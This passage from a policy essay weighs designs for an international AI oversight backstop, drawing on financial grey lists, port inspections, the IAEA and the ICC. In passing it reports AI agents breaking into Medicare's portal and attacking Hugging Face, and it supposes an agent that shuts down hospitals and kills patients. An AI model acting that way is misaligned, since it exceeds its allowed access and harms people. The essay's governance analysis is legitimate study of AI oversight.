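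Only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows came back after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This is a serious flaw in a backstop, which should reward a state for complying. An AI body could reduce this flaw by setting a date for members' restrictions to end automatically once a state has fixed the problem.

The lists have also changed countries' laws more clearly than they have reduced crime. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results do not show whether money laundering fell. In the world's least developed countries, assessors rated 84% of results as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A weak state can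 pass the right law but be unable to carry it out, so listing it may mostly punish it for lacking the capacity to do so.

An AI list would need companies to act on it, as banks act on the financial list. A hospital or law firm that buys access to a model has little reason to care whether an international body has criticised the developer's home country. Members could give buyers a reason by making them liable for harm from models developed in a listed state. The effect would still be uneven, since Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses from financial listing fell mostly on emerging and developing economies, and the most important host state for AI is not one of them.

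### Inspecting ships from lax states

In shipping, the response to bad regulators puts less pressure on governments and more on individual ships. A ship is subject to the laws of the state whose flag it flies, and some states earn money by registering ships they barely check. In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, a group of European governments agreed in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding to inspect foreign ships more systematically in their own ports.

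An inspector goes on board, checks the ship's certificates and looks more closely if something seems wrong. If the defects are dangerous, the port detains the ship until the owner repairs them. The ports share their results and rank flag states on white, grey and black lists by how often their ships are detained. They inspect high-risk ships about every six months and the safest ones every two or three years. If ports detain a ship from a black-listed flag three times within three years, the whole region refuses it entry for at least three months.

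About one inspection in ten led to a detention in 2000, compared with about one in 25 in recent years, even though inspectors now concentrate on riskier ships. Pierre Cariou and colleagues analysed 4,080 Swedish inspections in *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections* (2008) and found that a ship had 63% fewer reported defects at its next inspection. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, because a ship inspected at its worst is likely to look better next time.

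Ports do not need the flag state's permission, because the ship has entered their territory. They also apply the main safety conventions to ships from countries that never signed them, so that staying out of a treaty brings no advantage. Members could likewise insist on testing any AI model from an uncertified state before it reaches their customers. The developer of the hospital model would then have to repair its filter or lose those markets, whatever its government thought. A careful developer from the same country could pass the test and keep selling, which is fairer than banning every model from that country.

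For this reason, inspection at the border seems a better first response than a full trade ban. Like any market measure, however, it misses whatever doesn't pass through the markets that apply it. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers carrying Russian oil have avoided strict ports by sailing to countries with looser checks. Border inspection would similarly miss a model that a developer only uses internally, or whose weights anyone can download.

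### North Korea and the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. If its board of governors finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the board reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Some proposals would let an AI agency report states to the Security Council in the same way.

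North Korea's agreement with the IAEA came into force in April 1992. Within months, inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused access to two suspicious sites and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council, with China abstaining, called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

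A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council again that February, and the Council still imposed no sanctions. The Council first imposed nuclear sanctions on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and more than 13 years after the board's first report. North Korea conducted five more tests by 2017. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

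The inspectors detected the problem early and reported it. The failure came at the step that required the great powers to agree. They agreed faster on Iran, which the Council sanctioned less than eleven months after the IAEA's board reported it in February 2006. But even that would be far too slow for the hospital model, and Trager and colleagues reject this route for AI partly because it is slow and highly politicised. An AI treaty could still allow referrals to the Council, but they should not be the only consequence. Members' border tests should start automatically after a finding of failure, without a vote.

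North Korea also avoided some of its obligations by leaving the treaty. The Rome Statute handles withdrawal better, because a state's exit takes effect only after a year and does not end cases already under way. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, but in March 2025 its former president Rodrigo Duterte was arrested and sent to The Hague over killings committed while the country was a member. An AI treaty could similarly keep a state bound for any model whose training began before the state left.

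### Giving orders to a developer

A few international organisations can already give orders to companies. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in the deep ocean, can order a company to suspend operations to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. States accepted this power in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and each company accepts the Authority's control in a contract before it starts exploring. An AI treaty could make a similar contract a condition of training a frontier model, so that developers as well as governments consent in advance.

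But the United States never joined that convention. In 2025 a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the American government for permission to mine the international seabed, bypassing the Authority. A developer might do the same if one large host state stayed outside an AI treaty.

Even a state that has consented needs domestic law to make an order effective. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans, including José Medellín, because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held in Medellín v. Texas that American courts did not have to enforce the ruling, since Congress had passed no law to implement it. Texas executed Medellín that August.

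The EU avoids this problem by having national courts enforce the European Commission's fines against companies after checking only that the document is authentic. Disputes about whether a fine was justified go to the EU's own judges. An AI treaty could similarly require each member to pass a law that makes its courts enforce the international body's temporary orders within a day. If a legislature repealed the law, the other members would at least know in advance that courts there would no longer enforce the orders.

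A hostile government could go further and forbid the developer to obey the international body. The EU has done this since 1996 through a "blocking statute" meant to protect its companies from some American sanctions. A developer that received contradictory orders would most likely obey the government that can arrest its managers.

The government's attitude would matter less if outsiders could control the developer's computers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes schemes in which the member states jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can stop development by withholding its key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests licensing the use of chips and building limits into them that block a training run once it passes a set number of operations.

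The necessary technology is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware controls and found that those most important for treaties are also the least developed. It cites one estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to build such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips to come into use. Most chips already in data centres would lack them. A remote switch would also attract hackers, and a government might fear that a rival would use it during a crisis.

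Cutting off cloud services is a more practical option for now. If the developer of the hospital model serves its customers from rented computers in Ireland, an Irish regulator can order the cloud company to disconnect the model. The international body could ask every member where the model is hosted to give the same order on the same day. The developer could move the model to servers at home, but it might lose some time and capacity.

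One host state, the United States, already holds much of the power over chips. Brookings notes that American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. The United States can therefore put pressure on almost any other country's developers.

### "Unwilling or unable" as a reason for using force

The words "unwilling or unable" also appear in a very different area of law. Some governments claim they may use force against an armed group in another country without that country's consent if its government is unwilling or unable to stop the group's attacks. The United States made this argument to the UN in September 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State group in Syria. The argument relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies when "an armed attack occurs".

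The American law professor Ashley Deeks set out criteria for such claims in *"Unwilling or Unable"* (2012). The state that wants to use force should:

- seek the other state's consent or cooperation before acting alone
- ask it to deal with the threat, and give it enough time to respond
- make a reasonable assessment of its control and capacity in the area the threat comes from
- make a reasonable assessment of the measures it proposes to take
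- consider how it has behaved in earlier dealings

Deeks would let a state skip the request if it has strong reasons to think that the other government is colluding with the group or would warn it. She wanted the criteria to restrain states that were already using a vague test. She found no case in which a state had clearly said that it followed the test because the law required it, which weakens the claim that the test is customary law. Mexico and other governments have questioned the test, and critics fear that it lets powerful states decide for themselves when they may disregard a weaker state's borders.

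At the International Criminal Court, judges decide whether a state is unwilling or unable to act, and a suspect may then stand trial in The Hague. Under the self-defence doctrine, the state that wants to attack makes that decision itself, and the result may be an air strike. An international backstop would need to be much closer to the Court's model. None of its powers involves force, and all of them rest on a treaty that the host state has signed.

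The shared wording is risky because an AI body's procedure would produce almost exactly the evidence that Deeks asks for. Suppose an AI agent shuts down several hospitals and patients die. The body's records would show that the affected state had asked for help, how long it had waited, and what the host state's regulator could and could not do. If the body had also declared the host state "unable", the affected state might cite that finding to justify bombing the data centre. The affected state would still have to show that the shutdown was an armed attack, which is doubtful if nobody intended it, but a government under pressure may act before the legal question is settled. In 2003 the United States and Britain relied on old Security Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq, although the Council had refused to approve the war.

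Some writers on AI think force may be necessary. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that an international agreement to restrain AI needs credible deterrence, which in extreme cases might mean using military force to disrupt a project. Scher and colleagues also allow for disruption as a last resort. Both address dangers much greater than the hospital model. A government facing such a danger would have to justify an attack under the UN Charter, and a regulatory body's opinion of another country's regulator should not make the attack easier to justify.

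The drafters can reduce the risk by avoiding the phrase. The body could instead find that "no genuine and effective review has taken place", which is a judgement about the file on one model rather than about the country. The treaty should also state that no finding authorises force or counts as evidence of an armed attack. A government could ignore that sentence, but it could no longer claim to be acting on the body's behalf. The body should also keep the locations of data centres out of its published reports.

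## Limits that good design cannot remove

Five problems would remain even if governments adopted a backstop with clear tests for failure, short deadlines and automatic checks at members' borders. The most important host states might not join. Some governments will build frontier models themselves, and others may learn to do as little as the treaty allows. A powerful country can punish the international body for acting, and some harm is permanent.

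### Developers outside the treaty

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which have shown little interest in joining one. Leaders of more than 30 countries had signed the Call for control of frontier AI by mid-October 2026, according to Komaitis's *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026), but neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. Even if 150 countries joined a backstop without those two, it would have authority over very few frontier models.

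The Rome Statute offers a partial way around this problem. The ICC can try nationals of member states for crimes committed anywhere, and nationals of any state for crimes committed on a member's territory. An AI treaty could similarly claim authority over any model that causes harm in a member state. Australia could then take the Medicare break-in to the international body even if the United States stayed out, but this authority would not get an inspector into OpenAI's offices.

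An AI treaty that applied to nationals of non-member states would provoke the countries it was meant to reach. Van den Berg's *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States wants the ICC's powers to apply only to nationals of member states. China and Russia have similar concerns. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) reports that the leaders of the three countries adopted a declaration at a 2026 summit that stressed state consent and said the ICC and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction". The drafters of an AI treaty would have to choose between a narrow rule that does not cover the main developers and a broad one that those developers' governments will oppose.

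Partial coverage is still useful, because members can test imported models and switch off those hosted on their territory. Developers may also accept more than their governments do, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed Macron's declaration and the United States did not. Membership can also grow, as it did when Ukraine joined the Rome Statute in January 2025, more than 22 years after the treaty came into force. But the United States still has not joined, and AI will probably advance too quickly for membership to grow that slowly.

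### When the state is the developer

Complementarity works best if the regulator and the developer are separate and want different things. If a ministry or an army trains the model, the officials who should report its dangers work for the government that wants it. Oversight can then fail even if nobody passes an immunity law or appoints a friendly auditor.

The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention from the day it came into force in 1975, while secretly running a large weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible. The convention had no inspectors, but even good inspectors would have needed the army's permission to enter.

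The ICC had a similar problem in Kenya. Uhuru Kenyatta, one of the six suspects it had summoned, became president in 2013, so prosecutors needed evidence from the government he led. They dropped the charges against him in December 2014, days after the judges criticised Kenya for failing to cooperate properly.

A government can share a developer's interests without owning it. If its intelligence services depend on a private company's models to find flaws in foreign networks, the government will be nearly as reluctant as the company to delay the next model. The company's staff might be more willing to admit a problem than the officials who supervise them.

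States can reduce the conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it by giving the two roles to separate bodies. In 1974 the US Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and gave regulation to a separate agency. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires its members to separate the two functions. An AI treaty could include the same rule, which would probably work for a state-owned company that sells chatbots.

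The nuclear convention covers only civil power plants. Governments have let foreigners inspect their weapons mainly when they could inspect the other side's in return, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. Inspecting military AI would probably require a similar bargain between rivals. A backstop offers them no such exchange, only the threat of intervention.

### Doing the least that keeps the body out

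A state that wants to keep a case away from the ICC has a reason to investigate it itself. The Court's first prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, tried to use this incentive by "encouraging genuine national proceedings where possible", as Christian De Vos recounts in *Tracing an Idea, Building a Norm*. But the state only has to do enough to keep the Court out, which may be far less than justice requires. Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger.

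Geoff Dancy and Florencia Montal argue in *Unintended Positive Complementarity* (2017) that ICC investigations may increase national prosecutions for human rights abuses, even though the Court did not plan this. A government under investigation wants to look willing, which gives local lawyers and judges a chance to pursue cases they already wanted to bring. The effect is hard to isolate because the Court investigates countries that have just been through mass violence, where foreign donors often fund court reforms at the same time. The additional trials also may not be for the crimes the ICC was investigating.

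In *Complementarity in the Line of Fire* (2013), based on fieldwork in Uganda and Sudan, Sarah Nouwen found new laws and special courts but hardly any trials for international crimes. Sudan set up a special court for Darfur within days of the ICC opening its investigation in June 2005. A year later, the court had heard 13 cases, mostly for ordinary crimes such as theft. Uganda created a war crimes division in 2008, but it did not convict the rebel commander Thomas Kwoyelo until August 2024.

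Complementarity may even make some national institutions less critical of their own governments. Yahli Shereshevsky's *The Unintended Negative Effect of Positive Complementarity* (2020) examines how Israel's Supreme Court became more deferential in cases about the way the army fights. One plausible reason is that a ruling against the army would give the ICC's prosecutor an argument.

An AI regulator could find itself in the same position. If it records that the hospital model is dangerous, the international body has grounds to ask what it did next. The regulator can avoid creating that record by never running the test. Under the treaty, a missing test can count as a warning sign, but only for dangers that someone thought to list, and regulators will learn which ones are listed.

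The threat also has to be believable. Human Rights Watch's *Two tracks one destination* (2024) reports that in Guinea, Colombia, Georgia and Britain, prosecutors' influence on national authorities seemed to depend on how much those authorities feared an ICC investigation and how actively the prosecutors engaged with them. The largest host states have the least to fear from an AI body, so the incentive would be weakest where most frontier models are built.

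Still, reluctant action can leave something useful behind. A government that sets up a testing laboratory only to keep foreigners out still trains staff, and a later government may give them real work. Uganda's court did convict Kwoyelo, though it took 16 years. For countries with a modest AI industry, the effect would more likely be good than bad. The ICC's record is weaker evidence about Washington or Beijing, because the first 39 people it indicted were all African.

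### Sanctions and withdrawals

The ICC's dispute with the United States shows how much damage a non-member can do. President Trump authorised sanctions in February 2025 over the Court's investigations of American and Israeli conduct. WTOP News's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of the Court's 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former chief prosecutor and one other member of the prosecution staff. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge under sanctions, lost her credit cards, and her Amazon voice assistant stopped responding.

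In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio launched a wider campaign against the ICC, and the State Department promised to "systematically disable the ICC's ability to operate" (Just Security, *The State Department's Campaign Against the ICC Rests on a Misunderstanding*, 2026). On 9 October the United States sanctioned the Court itself. Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC" (quoted in Outlook India, *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC Hours After Former Judge Wins Nobel*, 2026).

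The US sanctions on the International Criminal Court are due to take full effect on 7 April 2027, because the US Treasury has allowed certain dealings with the Court for about six months. Human Rights Watch calls this period an ultimatum to the member states. Its *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains that foreign banks and technology companies may also drop the Court as a customer, since they could lose access to the American banking system if they ignore the sanctions.

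The sanctions had practical effects well before April. A medical care project for victims fell more than a year behind after a partner organisation pulled out, according to ABC News's *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026). The member states moved the Court's annual meeting from New York to The Hague because sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some participants away. The Court has also begun replacing Microsoft software on some of its computers.

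Seven states have formally begun the year-long process of leaving:

| State | Notice given in 2026 | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Niger | 18 June | Announced in 2025, when its military government accused the Court of "neocolonial repression" |
| Burkina Faso | 24 June | Announced jointly with Niger and Mali |
| Mali | 24 June | Announced jointly with Niger and Burkina Faso |
| Venezuela | 24 July | Had lost its appeal against the ICC's investigation |
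| Chad | 27 July | Cited an American request |
| Naoero, formerly Nauru | 23 September | Followed the start of the American campaign |
| Tajikistan | 20 November | Had twice failed to arrest Vladimir Putin, whom the ICC wants for war crimes |

American pressure doesn't explain all of these decisions, since the three Sahel states had announced theirs long before Rubio's campaign. The link to American pressure is clearer for Chad. Daily Sabah's *Int'l Criminal Court feels Trump's squeeze as more states exit* reports that an American official asked Chad's foreign minister on 23 July to reconsider membership, and that Chad announced its withdrawal four days later. Withdrawal is also reversible. Hungary cancelled its own in May 2026, four days before it would have taken effect.

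At the end of November 2026, the Court had 125 members, including the seven that are leaving, and they disagreed on how to respond. In the ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*, the leadership of their assembly demanded that the United States lift the sanctions. But van den Berg reports that several diplomats privately suggested clarifying the Court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states. She expected no agreement on reforms at that week's meeting. Seven lawsuits against the sanctions are before American courts, and Human Rights Watch is still urging the EU to activate its blocking statute.

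Supporters can reply that the Court has survived so far. Only its member states can dissolve it (JURIST, *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces*, 2026), and it was due to open Rodrigo Duterte's trial on 30 November. An AI body could prepare better by keeping its money outside American banks and running its own servers. It would cause less offence if it acted only against members.

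But an AI body would be more vulnerable than a criminal court. Judges can hear witnesses without Microsoft software, but evaluators can't examine an American model if American law forbids the developer to give them access. Withdrawals would also do more damage. The ICC will still have 118 members if all seven states leave, whereas an AI treaty that included both the United States and China could lose about half its practical value if one of them withdrew.

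### Harm that nobody can undo

In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA language models. Within about a week, someone posted them on a public forum, and Meta could not get the copies back. LLaMA was not very dangerous. If the same happened to the hospital model, the body might correctly find that the regulator's review had been a sham, but the finding would not remove the model from anyone's computer or help patients who had already died.

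The treaty could treat irreversible steps more strictly than reversible ones. A developer that sells access through its own servers can switch the model off, so a short hold might be enough. For publishing the weights, the treaty could require the developer to wait for the regulator's explicit approval, even after the deadline passes. This would also delay the publication of harmless models, which would hurt researchers and small companies.

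Even a strict rule only works for dangers that someone expects. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Medicare's portal or attack Hugging Face, and both incidents happened during work inside the company. A late intervention can still prevent the next incident, which is very useful after an intrusion into a statistics website but of little use after a catastrophe.

### How many failures could a backstop correct?

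A simple calculation shows how these limits combine:

share of national failures corrected = coverage × detection × timeliness × compliance

The values below are invented for illustration. Nobody has the data to estimate them. Of 100 national failures, the third column shows how many remain after each step:

| Factor and illustrative value | What it measures | Failures still on track for correction | Final share if only this factor rises by 0.1 |
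|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 0.6 | Share of failures within the treaty's reach | 60 | 19.6% |
| Detection, 0.7 | Share of those that the body discovers | 42 | 19.2% |
| Timeliness, 0.5 | Share of those it acts on before the harm | 21 | 20.2% |
| Compliance, 0.8 | Share of those where the state or developer obeys | 16.8 | 18.9% |

The body would correct about 17% of failures, even though three of the four factors seem fairly high. Raising a factor by 0.1 helps most when that factor is the smallest, which here is timeliness. Perfect timeliness would double the share of failures corrected to about 34%. To correct half of all failures, the body would need about 0.84 on every factor. The coverage value of 0.6 may also be too high. If the United States and China stayed out and coverage fell to 0.1, the body would correct under 3% of failures.

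The multiplication is exact only if each factor describes the failures left after the previous step. Separate averages can mislead because the factors are often correlated. Suppose half of the 60 covered failures happen in cooperative states, with values of 0.9 for detection, 0.7 for timeliness and 1 for compliance. The other half happen in hostile states, with values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. The averages are the same as in the table, but the body now corrects about 22 failures instead of 17. These corrections are unevenly distributed, covering 63% of the failures in cooperative states and 9% of those in hostile ones.

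Improving one factor can also lower another. Persuading a powerful host state to join might raise coverage from 0.6 to 0.9, but if that state often ignored the body and average compliance fell to 0.5, the result would drop slightly, to just under 16%. Acting faster can also reduce compliance if developers feel free to ignore hasty orders based on weak evidence.

The calculation also assumes that the backstop does not change the number of failures. If the body corrects 17% of failures, about 83 of every 100 remain uncorrected. If the treaty led states to do the minimum and failures rose from 100 to 120, about 100 would remain uncorrected, and the backstop would have achieved almost nothing. If fear of intervention reduced failures to 80, only about 67 would remain. A modest change in how governments behave could therefore matter more than all the body's interventions.

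Finally, some failures are more serious than others. Suppose that out of 100 failures, 99 would each cause one unit of harm and one would cause 1,000. If the international body corrected 17 of the small failures but missed the large one, it would prevent about 1.5% of the total harm.

### Would another design do better?

Komaitis proposes a network of national and independent evaluators instead of a global overseer. His precedent is the internet, where separate organisations write technical standards, allocate addresses and respond to security incidents. After the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988, incident-response teams multiplied across countries and sectors. In 1990 they formed a forum to exchange information. For AI, he wants comparable tests, shared incident reports, accreditation for institutes that can handle sensitive models, and controlled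 access to those models. He adds that a researcher in Nairobi may notice risks in local languages that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

The network would probably detect more failures than a single body. If it raised detection from 0.7 to 0.9 in the illustration, the result would rise to about 22%. But the comparison with the internet is weaker on compliance, because an internet provider that ignores the common standards can't exchange data with everyone else, while a developer that ignores a bad report from Nairobi can still release its model.

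A small club of states could act faster than a treaty with 150 members, but its value depends on who belongs to it. A club of the United States and China would cover most frontier developers, but each would have to judge the other's regulator, and countries such as Australia would have no vote. A club without the United States and China would have to rely on access to its markets to influence those developers.

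Direct international control would give one body exclusive authority over the most dangerous models. This goes much further than Støre's proposal. He compared his proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews's *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency inspects nuclear facilities but leaves states to run them.

The designs have different weaknesses:

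| Limit | Network of evaluators | Small club | Direct control | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main host states stay out | Can still test models on public sale | Has only market power | Cannot control their developers | Can still check imports |
| State builds the model | Probably gets no access | Rivals might inspect each other | Works only if the state gives up its own project | Depends on a review by the same state |
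| States do the minimum | Can publish the gaps | Members may excuse one another | No national review to fake | A serious risk |
| Retaliation | No single target, but developers can cut off access | Strong only with a great power inside | One large target | One smaller target |
| Irreversible harm | Earlier warnings | Fast if members agree | Can refuse permission beforehand | Short pauses beforehand |

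Direct control protects best against irreversible harm because it applies before national regulation fails. It also requires the most from the states least likely to accept it. The network is the easiest to start, and it could supply a backstop with evidence. The network and a backstop would work better together than either would alone, but neither would give inspectors access to military laboratories.

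In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that any world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He thinks the EU and the United States could restrain them now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that governments shouldn't wait for a treaty to enforce their own laws. But his plan requires a host state to prosecute its leading companies, and a backstop is meant for cases where the host state is unwilling to do so.

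### Waiting for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. The response to the Chernobyl disaster gives this view some support. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and another on emergency assistance.

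But neither convention let an international body shut down a dangerous reactor. Other crises have led to much slower agreements. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after Covid-19 began to spread, and the United States had left the negotiations by then. An AI disaster could also make governments less willing to cooperate. A country that suspected a foreign attack might classify its models and speed up its own military programme.

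Waiting for a crisis to prompt a treaty is an especially bad plan if the crisis is the irreversible harm that the treaty should have prevented. Smaller incidents might create enough pressure first, though the break-ins of summer 2026 have so far produced declarations rather than a treaty. Governments that support a backstop could draft its tests, deadlines and powers now, even if the United States and China refuse to discuss them until something goes wrong. Negotiators of the 1986 nuclear accident conventions could work quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on reporting accidents and providing emergency assistance.
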